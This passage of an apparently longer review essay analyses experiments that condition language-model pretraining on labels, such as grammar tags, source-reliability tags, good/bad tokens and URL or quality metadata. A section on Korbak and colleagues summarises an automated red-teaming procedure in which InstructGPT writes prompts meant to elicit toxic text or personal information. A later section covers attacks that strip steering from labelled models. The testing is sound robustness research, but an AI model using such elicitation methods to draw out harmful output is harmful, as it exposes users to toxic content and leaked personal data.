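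When a model gets no labels at inference, its input begins with five masks instead. Half of its training texts began the same way, so any poor performance can't be due to an unfamiliar input.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

The labels lowered the average loss only when the model also received them at inference. When all four models received no labels, the loss at position 10 was 0.7244 for the one trained without them and 0.7248 for the one trained with all five. At position 50, the losses were 0.7483 and 0.7479. The models' confidence also matched their accuracy about equally well.

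Higuchi and colleagues found the differences when they examined the models' internal activations. They trained simple linear classifiers to predict the rule choices from these activations, averaged over five consecutive tokens. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right for every level down to a given depth, so guessing would succeed half the time for one level and 3% of the time for all five. At the start of a text, the classifiers scored close to guessing on the models trained with three or five labels, well below their score on the model trained without labels. By 50 or 100 tokens, the gap had largely closed.

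They also gave each model the opening of a text, let it write the rest, and used a parser to check whether the result was grammatical. The table gives the share of grammatical texts by the length of the opening.

| Levels labelled in training | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
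| 3 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

With a five-token prompt, training with three labels cut the share of grammatical texts from 81% to 7%, and training with five cut it to zero. With a 25-token prompt, the models trained with one or three labels were 6 to 7 percentage points ahead of the unlabelled model. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that labels help when the prompt is long, but this holds only for models trained with some of the five labels. The model trained with all five was 1.4 points ahead of the unlabelled model at 25 tokens and 1 point behind at 50, and both differences are within the reported spread.

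Their explanation is that labelled training texts give a model no practice in inferring the grammar from the prompt. A model that sees labels half the time therefore gets better at using a known grammar but worse at recognising an unknown one. A long prompt makes recognition easy again. Part of the deficit could simply come from having seen half as many unlabelled texts, and training a baseline on half the data would show whether it does.

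However, the zeros in the table are hard to reconcile with the equal losses. Every real continuation is grammatical, so a model that gives all grammatical continuations a total probability of 1% must have a loss of at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, on each text. Even spread over 240 tokens, that is about 0.02 nats per token, some forty times the largest difference between the models at any position in the published table. The unlabelled model might have an equally high loss for some other reason, but a simpler explanation is that the models always chose the most probable next token. A tiny difference in probability could then cause an error at the same point in every text. The unlabelled model's score of zero after one token fits this, since with random sampling it should do about as well from one token as from five.

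If so, the fall from 81% to zero exaggerates how much the models differ. The classifier results are better evidence that labelled training weakens a model's ability to infer the label, because they don't depend on how the models choose their next token. This effect may not hold on real text, where *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that training with finer-grained metadata improved a model's internal encoding of topic, with no metadata at inference.

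### Useful facts among junk

A label can also affect how much a model learns from the labeled text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, in sentences built from randomly chosen templates. These facts, together with a choice of pronoun, amount to 47.6 bits per person. Subtracting the model's remaining loss on the facts from this amount gives the number of bits it has stored per person, and a similar calculation covers the names. The model's capacity ratio is the total number of bits stored, for facts and names, divided by the number of parameters.

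When training contained only useful biographies and each person's facts appeared 100 times, the model stored about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li then made useful biographies only one eighth of the training tokens. The rest were "junk" biographies of 100 million other people. The junk was as well written as the useful biographies because it came from the same templates, but the average person in it appeared at most about 0.2 times in a typical run, too rarely for the model to learn their facts.

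In some runs, every useful biography began with a special token with no prior meaning. The table compares how much useful knowledge models stored with the amount stored after 100 exposures without junk.

| Other seven eighths of the training tokens | Exposures to each useful fact | Without a label | With a label on useful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 1/3 | equal |
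| 100 million people | 600 | 1/1.5 | not tested |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 1/1.3 | not tested |
| 1,000 people, repeated constantly | 100 | equal | not tested |

For a model with 100 million parameters, the junk would reduce the stored knowledge from about 100 million bits to 5 million, and the label would bring it back to 50 million. Allen-Zhu and Li tuned the failing runs more carefully than the successful ones, so their comparison probably doesn't overstate the label's benefit. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm (bottom row), so dilution alone doesn't explain the great harm done by junk that kept presenting new ones.

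The token raised the amount stored tenfold, which is surprising because a token that marks one biography in eight carries at most 0.54 bits per biography. The bound on what a label can save applies to a perfectly trained model, and these models were far from perfectly trained. A plausible explanation is that, without the token, every junk biography also changes the weights that store useful facts, whereas the token lets the model handle the two kinds of text differently. The experiment did not test this.

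Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org in front of web pages would have the same effect. They are extrapolating from an experiment in which a single token perfectly separated useful text from junk. They also measured the facts the model stored, but didn't test whether it writes differently when the token is swapped. A model could therefore benefit from the token in training and still fail a swap test.

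Later work gives clearer evidence that mixing data harms learning than that source labels help. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies with web text and found that models learned almost none of the biographies until the biographies' share of the mixture passed a critical value, which depended on model size. Their main experiments did not include a source label. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later paper in Allen-Zhu's series, reuses the biographies to compare model architectures. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the label result.

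*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) seems to conflict with these results. The study added meaningless or shuffled text to a pool of 670 million tokens from the web, with up to eight times as much shuffled text as original. Large models were surprisingly robust to the meaningless text, and with enough training they even improved from the shuffled text. But the study measured average loss, which can stay low while a model forgets thousands of rare facts. Its junk was also easy to recognise from the text, unlike the junk biographies.

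### How far the results apply to quality scores

The junk in the biography experiment was indistinguishable from useful text until the reader recognised the name, so the label supplied information that was otherwise hard to get. Real low-quality text is often recognisable from its first sentence. A model may then learn to treat it differently without any label, so leaving it unlabelled should do less damage, and labelling it should help less, than the experiment's factors of 20 and 10 suggest. The result is more relevant to quality scores that measure something the text does not show, such as whether a well-written claim is true.

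The grammar labels are closer to quality labels in that the text gradually reveals them. The difficulty with short prompts may therefore carry over. If a developer trains a model with quality tokens and then lets users omit them, the model could be worse at judging what kind of text a short prompt calls for. This applies to use without a token, and is only weak evidence of how the model behaves when a user asks for *good*.

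Unlike quality scores, the grammar labels are also exact and equally common. A grammar label identifies the rule that produced the text, while a toxicity score summarises many features and may be wrong about all of them. Two grammar labels at the same level each mark half the texts, but a *bad* token may appear on one in twenty.

An artificial language would allow an unusually clean swap test, because the experimenter could request each grammar in turn and parse the output to see whether it followed the requested rules. Higuchi and colleagues instead generated text only with the labels masked, and their parser accepted rules from either set at every level, so it could not tell whether a text kept to one grammar. The lower loss with labels shows that the models used the labels, but not how reliably a label controls what they write.

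### Wrong labels and missing labels

Neither study included a wrong label. The closest synthetic test of label noise comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions that linked made-up aliases to famous people, and on separate questions and answers about those aliases. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, while those with the unreliable tag contradicted them. For example, if a reliable definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, a question about what xyz did would have the answer "Queen".

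The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new definitions, without any questions about the new aliases. Its later answers showed that it had absorbed the definitions with the reliable tag more strongly, even though all the new definitions were correct. The training loss was practically the same for both tags, so, as in the grammar study, it did not reflect the difference in what the model had learned.

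Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the share of definitions whose tag was correct. At 50%, the tag was uninformative, and the model ignored it and relied on whether a definition agreed with the answers. As the tags became more accurate, the difference in how much the model absorbed definitions with each tag grew. At 95%, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. The model therefore relied too heavily on the tags in the 5% of cases where they were wrong.

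*Taken out of context* (2023) gives a similar result for a much larger model. Its fine-tuning data attributed descriptions of fictitious chatbots to two invented news sources that contradicted each other. Descriptions without a source name agreed with one source more often than the other, making that source the more reliable one. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, learned to give the more reliable source's answer in every condition tested.

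Both experiments test which statements a model treats as true after training, not what it writes when a user supplies the tag. The evidence that the reliable tag helps is also mixed. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two training stages. Still, a gap between two tags may come mainly from harm done by the bad tag. A swap test on quality tokens would need a third run without a token to detect this.

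No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to flip labels at random in a synthetic text corpus or to vary the share of texts that carry a label. Higuchi and colleagues kept that share at one half. Allen-Zhu and Li kept it at one eighth, but their models recovered fully when exposures rose from 100 to 300. The same share of labelled text can therefore have different effects depending on the amount of training.

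*Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) tests flipped labels in image generation. Its experiments include CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with 40% random label noise. The noise made the models less likely to generate the requested class. A correction method by Na and colleagues, which recovers clean predictions from noisy labels, failed when the noise was high.

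The closest comparison for coverage uses real sentences with automatically generated grammar tags. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) studies translation between Spanish and a variety of Nawatl, an indigenous language of Mexico. Tagging 29.5% of sentences gave almost no gain on development data, with a score of 51.31 with tags and 51.22 without on a measure of overlap with reference translations. With tags on 95.8% of sentences, translation into Spanish improved by 1.33 points and translation into Nawatl by 0.51. The tagger with higher coverage also had more rules and a filter for bad tags, and the sentences that the other tagger missed were not a random selection, so the improvement may be due as much to better tags as to higher coverage.

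## Pretraining with a token before every sentence

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues ran the founding test of quality tokens on real text. They trained small language models from scratch with *good* or *bad* before almost every sentence, and compared them with models trained on the same data in five other ways.

### The models and the rival methods

All the models used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 124 million parameters. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, roughly the amount that makes the best use of computing power at that size. The text for the toxicity and personal information tasks came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and other documents. The Python task used 1.5 million files from GitHub.

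The toxicity classifier, Detoxify, estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. The style checker counts violations of Python's style guide, PEP 8, per character. The personal information detector counts phone numbers, email addresses, and the names of people, places and organisations, also per character. A sentence about the history of Paris can therefore be labelled *bad* even though it reveals nothing private. A model that learns this systematic error will avoid proper names when prompted with *good*.

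The methods differ in how they treat bad text. In the table, R is the reward, which is the negative of the scorer's number.

| Method | Treatment of a bad sentence or line |
|---|---|
| Standard training | The model imitates it like any other |
| Conditional training | The model imitates it after the token *bad* |
| Filtering | Removed if the document's average reward is too low |
| Unlikelihood training | The model learns to make its words less probable |
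| Reward-weighted regression | The model imitates it with weight exp(R/β) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but with R measured against the reward the model expects |

The two weighted methods did only slightly better than standard training. For reward-weighted regression, the settings may explain this. On toxicity, β was 1 and R lies between −1 and 0, so the weight never falls below e⁻¹, or 0.37. Even a sentence the classifier rated as certainly toxic counted more than a third as much as a harmless one. On personal information, β was 10 and rewards were close to zero, because the detector divides the number of items it finds by the number of characters. One detected item in 50 characters gives a weight of 0.998, almost the same as the weight of 1 in standard training.

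### Results under *good*

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 unprompted samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model. The toxicity averages given earlier come from these samples: 0.0141 for standard training and 0.0011 for conditional training under *good*, a 13-fold difference. Conditional training also had the lowest score on personal information, while filtering had the lowest on Python style. The conditionally trained models' scores were still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered them further.

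Conditional training did little harm to general ability, except on code. The main measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence from the much larger GPT-3, reflects how improbable GPT-3's text is under each small model. On this measure, conditional training had the best trade-off between clean output and ability among the methods that used feedback. It slightly outperformed standard training on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 points and the personal information model 72.5, compared with 72.1 for standard training in both cases. All these differences are within the reported spread. On HumanEval, which tests whether generated programs work, conditional training did worse than standard training and no better than filtering or the weighted methods.

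The samples also used a less varied vocabulary than those from standard training, and the samples from filtering were somewhat less varied too. This is to be expected of any method that imitates only part of the corpus, and the toxicity model imitated only a very small part under *good*.

### *Good* was the rare token

For each task, Korbak and colleagues tried several thresholds between *good* and *bad* and kept the one with the best combination of sample score and divergence from GPT-3. They judged every threshold by samples generated with the *good* token, so the selection did not favour thresholds that made the model's output differ between the two tokens.

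For personal information and Python style, the threshold was zero, so a sentence or line got *good* only if the scorer found nothing wrong with it. For toxicity, the threshold was a probability of 0.00056, and the model's Hugging Face page lists the same value. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Korbak and colleagues said that only about the safest 5% of sentences got *good* and the rest got *bad*. They did not name the task, but it was probably toxicity, since the zero threshold used for the other two tasks gives *good* to every sentence without a detected fault.

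This reverses the proportions in the earlier worked examples, where *bad* was rare. Here *good* would greatly change a perfect model's prediction compared with having no label, and *bad* would barely change it.

Such a strict threshold also changes what the tokens mean. A sentence with one chance in a thousand of being toxic got *bad*, so the tokens mostly separated harmless sentences from even more harmless ones. The meaning of *good* came to include the topics and styles that Detoxify scores lowest. A developer who wants civil text in general would get text with those topics and styles, and couldn't tell the difference from the scores, because Detoxify also scored the samples.

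Every training sentence labelled *good* scored at most 0.00056, but the samples generated with the *good* token averaged 0.0011, about twice that limit. This may be partly because whole samples were scored instead of single sentences, partly because the model learned the token imperfectly, and partly because most of each sample had no token in front of it.

### One token per sentence

Korbak and colleagues report that tokens work better before each sentence or line than at coarser levels, but they give no figures. One likely reason for the improvement is that finer levels provide more labels. The training text has 1.95 million documents but, at 25 tokens per sentence, about 133 million sentences.

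Castillo and colleagues, who label segments for the same purpose, suggest that the model also benefits from training on documents in which the label changes. This helps when a user's prompt is worse than the reply they want. Training data with one label per document contains no examples of text improving after a new label, whereas sentence labels provide examples of bad text followed by *good* and a civil sentence. However, such examples are scarce in hostile passages because only 5% of sentences are labelled *good*.

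Labeling each sentence creates a problem at inference, because the user supplies only one token but a reply usually has several sentences. The toxicity and personal information runs blocked both tokens during generation, so the model had to write every later sentence without a label. The Python runs blocked only *bad*, so the model could put *good* before each new line. A later step removed these tokens from the finished code.

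Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences without a token to help the model's general ability, so its training included some unlabelled sentences. This brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3 and made its output only negligibly less clean. Their explanation is that GPT-3's text contains no quality tokens, so it differs from the training data of a model that always had them.

The unlabelled 1% also determines what the model should do after its first sentence. Since the missing labels were chosen at random, an unlabelled sentence is as likely to be bad as any other sentence in the same context. In a perfect model, the opening *good* would therefore directly control only the first sentence, and later sentences would stay clean mainly because clean sentences tend to follow clean ones. Real models may well apply the first token to the whole text, but inserting *good* before every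 generated sentence would match the training more closely and could plausibly bring the toxicity score below 0.0011.

Korbak and colleagues do not report a comparison with a larger unlabelled share, which would show how much coverage matters. They did train Python models with larger shares. One configuration on Hugging Face leaves 25% of lines unlabelled, and another leaves 10%. These runs also differ from the published one in other settings, so their scores would not isolate the effect of coverage. Google's PaLM 2 later used tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining text.

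### Labels throughout or only at the end

Developers usually train a model on unlabelled text first and correct its behaviour afterwards. To imitate this, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and gave them feedback for the rest. All runs used the same text in the same order. The scores for personal information, in detected items per character, were as follows:

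| When the model received feedback | Score | Characters per detected item |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 0.0013 | 770 |
| The last 1.66 billion tokens | 0.0018 | 560 |
| The last 300 million tokens or so | 0.0023 | 430 |

The paper attributes the bottom score to fine-tuning on 3.3 billion tokens, but that is the size of the whole training set. Its description of the setup gives 300 million tokens for this shorter run, and Korbak and colleagues give 330 million, exactly a tenth of the total, in their LessWrong post. The paper also calls feedback throughout training "two to three times more effective" than the shorter run, but the ratio of the two scores is 1.8.

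The late-labelled models still did worse after this. On personal information, the fully labelled model scored only as badly after ten rounds of adversarial prompting as a late-labelled model did after one.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that learning good behaviour from the start is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, though they say they have no strong evidence for this. The scores above cannot establish it, because the late models saw labels later and also saw fewer of them. It would be better to compare the model that had labels only in the second half of training with one that had labels on half of the text, spread evenly over training.

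Late labelling has a further disadvantage. The embeddings of *good* and *bad* (the vectors that represent them) both started near the average of the existing vocabulary, so they were nearly identical. At the first step of fine-tuning, the model therefore responded almost identically to the two tokens, and it had to learn the whole difference between them from the remaining text.

The early drop in performance lasts for the first 100 million tokens, which is 6% of the longer fine-tuning run but about 30% of the shorter one, so some of the shorter run's poor result may come from this initial effect of adding new tokens. Labels written as ordinary words, like those of Cui and colleagues, avoid the problem because a word such as "high" already has a different embedding from "low".

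### Prompts that contradict the token

The experiment's best evidence on whether a token can outweigh the prefix comes from adversarial prompts. Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, to write prompts likely to draw out toxic text, personal information or badly styled code. They scored each prompt by the average score of 512 replies from the target model. They then gave InstructGPT four of the prompts so far, favoring those with high scores, and had it write 20 more. They ran this procedure for ten rounds and repeated it ten times for each model and task.

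Conditional training was much more robust than standard training on average. On toxicity and personal information, its scores after ten rounds were up to a factor of ten lower than the standard model's, and lower than the standard model's after a single round. Unlikelihood training was even more robust on toxicity but was the least robust method on personal information.

However, every method's scores kept rising and had not clearly leveled off after ten rounds. The token made harmful replies rarer, but a persistent adversary could still find prompts that produced more of them. The comparison may also favor the methods that used feedback, because Korbak and colleagues tuned the attack's settings to get the worst replies from the standard model.

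The token's position made the test harder than necessary. *Good* came before the adversarial prompt, which was usually the beginning of an unfinished sentence. On toxicity, this put *good* directly before an insult, the kind of unfamiliar input described earlier. A complete hostile sentence, then *good*, then the reply would have matched the order of the training text. It would also have been closer to the situation that matters to users, where someone else has written the hostile part.

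The paper also lists the three highest-scoring prompts found against each model. Their scores show a different picture from the averages.

| Task | Standard training | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.15 |
| Personal information | 0.036, 0.022, 0.020 | 0.058, 0.058, 0.054 |
| Python style | 0.41, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.71, 0.37, 0.34 |

On toxicity, the worst prompts were far less effective against the conditionally trained model, though they still raised its score to 0.16, about 145 times its average without a prompt. On the other two tasks, the worst prompts produced higher scores with conditional training than with standard training.

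These lists are weak evidence that the tokens failed there. Each model had its own search, so the prompts differ, and a single lucky find can decide which model looks worse. The three entries for personal information under conditional training are close variants, so they count as roughly one discovery. On Python style, the score covered both the prompt and the reply, so a prompt full of style errors gets a high score whatever the model adds. At most, the lists show that *good* can give little protection against a few prompts even when the average score is low.

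The adversarial test also lacks a run with *bad* in front of the same prompts, so it cannot separate the token's effect from a general improvement in the model.

### What the model writes under *bad*

The paper reports no samples written under *bad*, so it does not contain a full swap test. When a reader on LessWrong asked about this, Korbak and colleagues replied that the models tended to write toxic text when they tried *bad*. They gave no figures and said they had not systematically compared what the models can do under the two tokens.

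The 5% figure allows a rough prediction of what a measurement would find. If the standard model's score of 0.0141 represents the whole mixture of sentences, and *good* accounts for 5% of it, then the score under *bad* should be

(0.0141 − 0.05 × 0.0011) / 0.95 = 0.0148.

This estimate is only approximate because it treats the opening token as if it controlled the whole sample. It implies that switching from *good* to *bad* would raise toxicity 13-fold, but to a level hardly above that of ordinary output. That does not fit well with the remark that *bad* tends to produce toxic text. The remark may rest on a few striking samples, or the model may have learned a stronger meaning for *bad* than its training text supports. Counting toxic samples under both tokens would distinguish between these explanations.

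The prediction also makes the missing swap test less serious for toxicity than it would be with balanced labels. Since 95% of sentences were labeled *bad*, output under *bad* should be close to a standard model's output, which the paper does compare with output under *good*. For personal information and Python style, *good* was probably much more common, so standard output is a poor substitute for output under *bad*.

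Anyone with a modest computer could run the swap test. Ecosyste.ms' *pretraining-with-human-feedback* (2023), a catalogue entry that reproduces the documentation for the experiment's code, lists trained models for all three tasks. The evaluation program generates and scores samples for each scenario in a configuration file, so the test needs one more scenario that begins with *bad*.

LAION, a group that releases open datasets and models, informally tested another model by swapping its labels. Its *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* shows the base model acting as a helpful chatbot under one set of labels and a very unhelpful one under another. LAION presents this as a toy example, and two selected outputs aren't enough to tell how often the labels work.

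### Larger models

When asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters, Korbak and colleagues said they were not sure. They saw weak encouragement in how the scores improved with more data. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have directly replicated the experiment at that scale, with *good* or *bad* before each sentence and the same tasks.

The closest successor is the work of Castillo and colleagues, who trained models with 412 million and about 3 billion parameters. Each label covers a segment of roughly 256 tokens, much longer than a sentence but shorter than most documents. The label lists features of the coming text, such as its topics, rather than giving a single quality rating. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down another model's internal activity into many separate parts, few of which are active at once. The larger model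 uses 844 groups of these features, and its labels can mark each group as present or absent.

Castillo and colleagues process the labels in a separate encoder instead of placing them in the text. The part of the model that writes text can read this encoder but not change it. Between segments, the model predicts the features of the next one, and a user steers it by shifting that prediction towards the features they want.

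The researchers tested the models by asking for a concept and then adding adversarial text designed to remove it from the reply. When another language model wrote the adversarial text and improved it over several attempts, the 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept. Two stronger open models that received the request as an ordinary instruction kept 26% and 19%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning removed 2 of 37 concepts from the labelled model and 21 of 47 from Pythia, a similar-sized model that had learned to follow such requests only in fine-tuning.

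Pythia differs from the labelled model in pretraining data and design, so the smaller pair gives a cleaner comparison. For that pair, Castillo and colleagues trained a 399-million-parameter model without the encoder on the same data. After the attacks, the labelled model scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the requested concept, while the best steering method on the model without the encoder scored at most 0.83.

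These results make it more plausible that a signal learned throughout pretraining can withstand a contrary prompt. They don't show that a quality token in the text would do so at the same scale. The separate channel and the spliced documents were both meant to make the model rely on its labels, and none of the reported baselines was pretrained with *good* and *bad* in the text. An attacker who could write directly into the model's internal layers still removed most of the steering.

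## Pretraining with document-level quality scores

Putting one label at the top of each document adds fewer tokens than putting one before every sentence. Web text usually has a label already, because a crawl records the address of each page. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used these addresses as labels in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared addresses with topics and quality scores in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, and *Beyond URLs*, also from the Swiss university EPFL, repeated the comparison with finer labels. Cui and colleagues used only quality labels, on a larger model.

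Quality labels can help in two separate ways. They may help the model learn more from the same text, which improves its benchmark scores even when the user supplies no label. They may also steer the model, so that its output changes with the label. A model that ignores labels lacks only the second effect, but most published results are about the first.

| Work | Model and training text | Label | Different labels | Text without a label | Loss on the label |
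|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 600 million to 8 billion parameters, 80 to 160 billion tokens | Web domain | One per website | Final 10% | No |
| Fan and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Address, quality score, or topic and format | 3 scores, 576 topic and format pairs | Random 10% | No |
| *Beyond URLs* | As above | As above, with finer scores and topics | Up to 26 scores | Random 10% | Only when the label follows the text |
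| Cui and colleagues | 7.5 billion parameters, about 106 billion tokens | Quality in words, from low to high | 5 | About 85% | Yes |

### Web addresses and a final phase without them

For the first 90% of training, Gao and colleagues began each document with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". They computed no loss on this line, because training on it had slightly hurt results in early tests. They left the addresses out for the final 10%, which they call the cooldown.

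Their main model, which had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens, then averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks with no address in the prompt. A model trained in the standard way averaged 55.7% and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The gain was 0.6 points at 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but only 0.2 at 600 million.

Each of these figures comes from one run. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of standard training on three different samples of text, and the averages had a standard deviation of 0.1. Runs that share 90% of their training probably vary less than independent ones, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

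The meaning of the address did not matter for learning. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the model still averaged 56.7%. When they kept only the ending, such as "org", it averaged 56.2%, which preserved half the gain. They conclude that the label helps by showing the model which documents belong together. If so, a three-level quality score would help little, because it sorts the whole corpus into three very large groups.

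The cooldown makes the model usable without an address. A model that saw an address on every document averaged only 50.3% without one, because unlabelled prompts were unfamiliar. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 37.2%, compared with 64.8% for standard training. When 10% of the training documents had no address, the average rose to 56.4% if they were spread evenly through training and 56.7% if they came at the end. Including some unlabelled text therefore matters much more than where it appears. Doubling the cooldown to 20% barely changed the average (56.8%), and tripling it lowered the average to 56.2%.

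These results don't show whether the cooldown also makes the model respond less to the address. Gao and colleagues changed the address at inference only for the model after its cooldown, so they have no earlier result for comparison. Fan and colleagues trained a model on the same two-phase schedule but report only its scores without an address.

The cooldown contains no addresses, so it never rewards the model for ignoring one. But the weights keep changing for 16 billion tokens while nothing maintains the response to an address, so the response could fade. Running the same swap test on the checkpoints before and after the cooldown would show whether it does, without any new training.

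### Addresses, topics and quality scores compared

Fan and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. They put the label between two special tokens at the start of every 4,096-token sequence, so the label recurs throughout a long document. They left nothing between these tokens in a random 10% of the training text and in the ordinary evaluation.

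FineWeb-Edu comes with a quality score for each page. A small model, trained on ratings by a larger language model, estimates the page's educational value from 0 to 5. The dataset contains only pages whose rounded score is at least 3, which leaves three levels (3, 4 and 5).

The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks, in percent. In the last column, the prompt also includes a label that Fan and colleagues chose to suit the benchmark.

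| Label in training | No examples in the prompt | Five examples | Five examples and a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 | not reported |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 | not reported |

Only the address sped up learning. With five examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses matched the final score of standard training after 60 billion of its 100 billion tokens. Training with the quality score brought no gain, and it lowered the result by 0.9 points when the prompt had no examples. This resembles the grammar study, where models trained with labels did badly on short prompts without labels, though each figure here comes from a single run.

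Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from training with domains and then a cooldown. Their version averaged 46.7% with five examples, the same as standard training. They suggest that differences in data, model and evaluation software may be responsible. The kind of address may matter too, since *Beyond URLs* found that the domain alone gave 47.2% and the full address 47.7%. But Gao and colleagues saw almost no difference between the two on their data.

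The experiments with parts of addresses also show that training loss and attention can mislead as signs of a useful label. The part of an address after the domain often summarises the page, so the model can copy words from it. This part alone lowered the loss almost as fast as the full address did, but it raised the benchmark average only to 46.9%. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Much of the attention to the address went to the opening "https", which contains no information about the page, and training with that part alone gave a benchmark average of 46.6%. A developer who sees a model attending to its quality token therefore can't conclude that the token affects the output.

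### Coarse and fine quality scores

*Beyond URLs* kept the scorer, the model and the dataset but made the score finer. The researchers multiplied the raw score by ten and dropped the decimals, so a page with 3.47 got the label 34, where rounding would have given 3. The labels run from 25 to 50. The researchers also made the topics finer by letting a language model describe each page freely, and they tried putting each label after the document instead of before it.

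Standard training averaged 46.7% in this comparison. None of the models received a label at inference.

| Label in training | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse quality score | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Fine quality score | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Five tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 | not tested |

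When placed before the document, the fine score beat the coarse one by 0.7 points, and after 60 billion tokens it matched the final result of standard training. The scorer and training setup were the same for both scores, so the gap between them must come from granularity or chance. The fine score's 26 labels can carry at most 4.7 bits of information about a document, compared with 1.6 bits for the coarse score's three labels.

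However, chance is hard to rule out. The coarse results match those of Fan and colleagues to the last decimal on all nine benchmarks, so they apparently come from the same single run. *Beyond URLs* averaged three runs only for labels that had beaten standard training, so a coarse run that scored low by chance would not have been repeated. Two benchmarks also account for the whole gap. The fine score was ahead by 4.4 points on CommonsenseQA and by 2.6 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On the other seven, the coarse score was very slightly ahead on average.

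Some of the fine score's gain over standard training may come from the extra tokens themselves, regardless of their content. The five identical tokens carry no information about the document, yet they produced two thirds of that gain. The two special tokens with nothing between them produced no gain, so if extra tokens do help, the benefit must come from the few additional positions. Shuffling the fine scores among the documents and training again would show how much of the gain depends on the scores being correct.

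The model also seems to have used the identical tokens to track quality on its own. Its attention to the five tokens differed between invented documents of low, medium and high quality. This suggests that the text already reveals much of what a quality score would add. Such redundancy makes a label easy to ignore.

When the label came after the document, the coarse score did better than the fine one. The model then has to predict the label from the text, and the researchers suspect that predicting the fine score's two digits took up capacity it could have used for other skills. A label after the document might improve learning, but it can't steer that document, which is already complete.

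### Five levels with a large gain

Cui and colleagues obtained much larger gains with only five quality levels. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on a mixture in which only selected mathematics and code documents had labels. It averaged 48.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1% for a model trained the standard way. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 50.2% and 35.8%, respectively.

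The gain does not necessarily contradict Fan and colleagues' result, because Cui and colleagues supplied a label at inference. When they withheld the label in the related check described earlier, the model did about as well as the baseline. Fan and colleagues found the same for their coarse score when they tested without labels and included five examples in the prompts.

With a label present, Cui and colleagues gained 5.6 points over standard training, while Fan and colleagues gained 0.3. The range of quality in the data could plausibly explain this difference. FineWeb-Edu already excluded the worst pages, so a label could only separate good pages from better ones. Cui and colleagues also saw smaller gains on heavily curated fine-tuning data. But the two studies also differ in scorer, model size, subject matter and loss, and no experiment varies these one at a time.

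The wording of the prompt can also change the scores of a model that never trained with labels. When Cui and colleagues continued training an existing model on the same mixture, their baseline averaged 46.8% with the five quality labels available at evaluation and 49.6% with short written critiques available instead. On the MATH benchmark, the difference was 9.1 points.

Cui and colleagues also trained a model with a critique of one or two sentences at the top of each document, which can convey much more than one of five quality labels. This model averaged 55.7%, compared with 53.1% for the model trained with the five labels. But relative to the baseline with the same kind of opening text, the critique model gained 6.1 points and the label model gained 6.3, so on these averages the extra detail did not make conditional training more effective.

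Labels still made a difference late in pretraining. Cui and colleagues took a 12-billion-parameter model that had seen 18 trillion tokens and trained it further on either mathematics or code. With labels, the model scored 10.3 points higher on the programming test HumanEval than it did without them, but 4.7 points lower on MBPP, another programming test. On the mathematics test GSM8K, its score fell from 92.1% before the extra training to 78.3% without labels, but only to 87.5% with them.

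### Changing the label at inference

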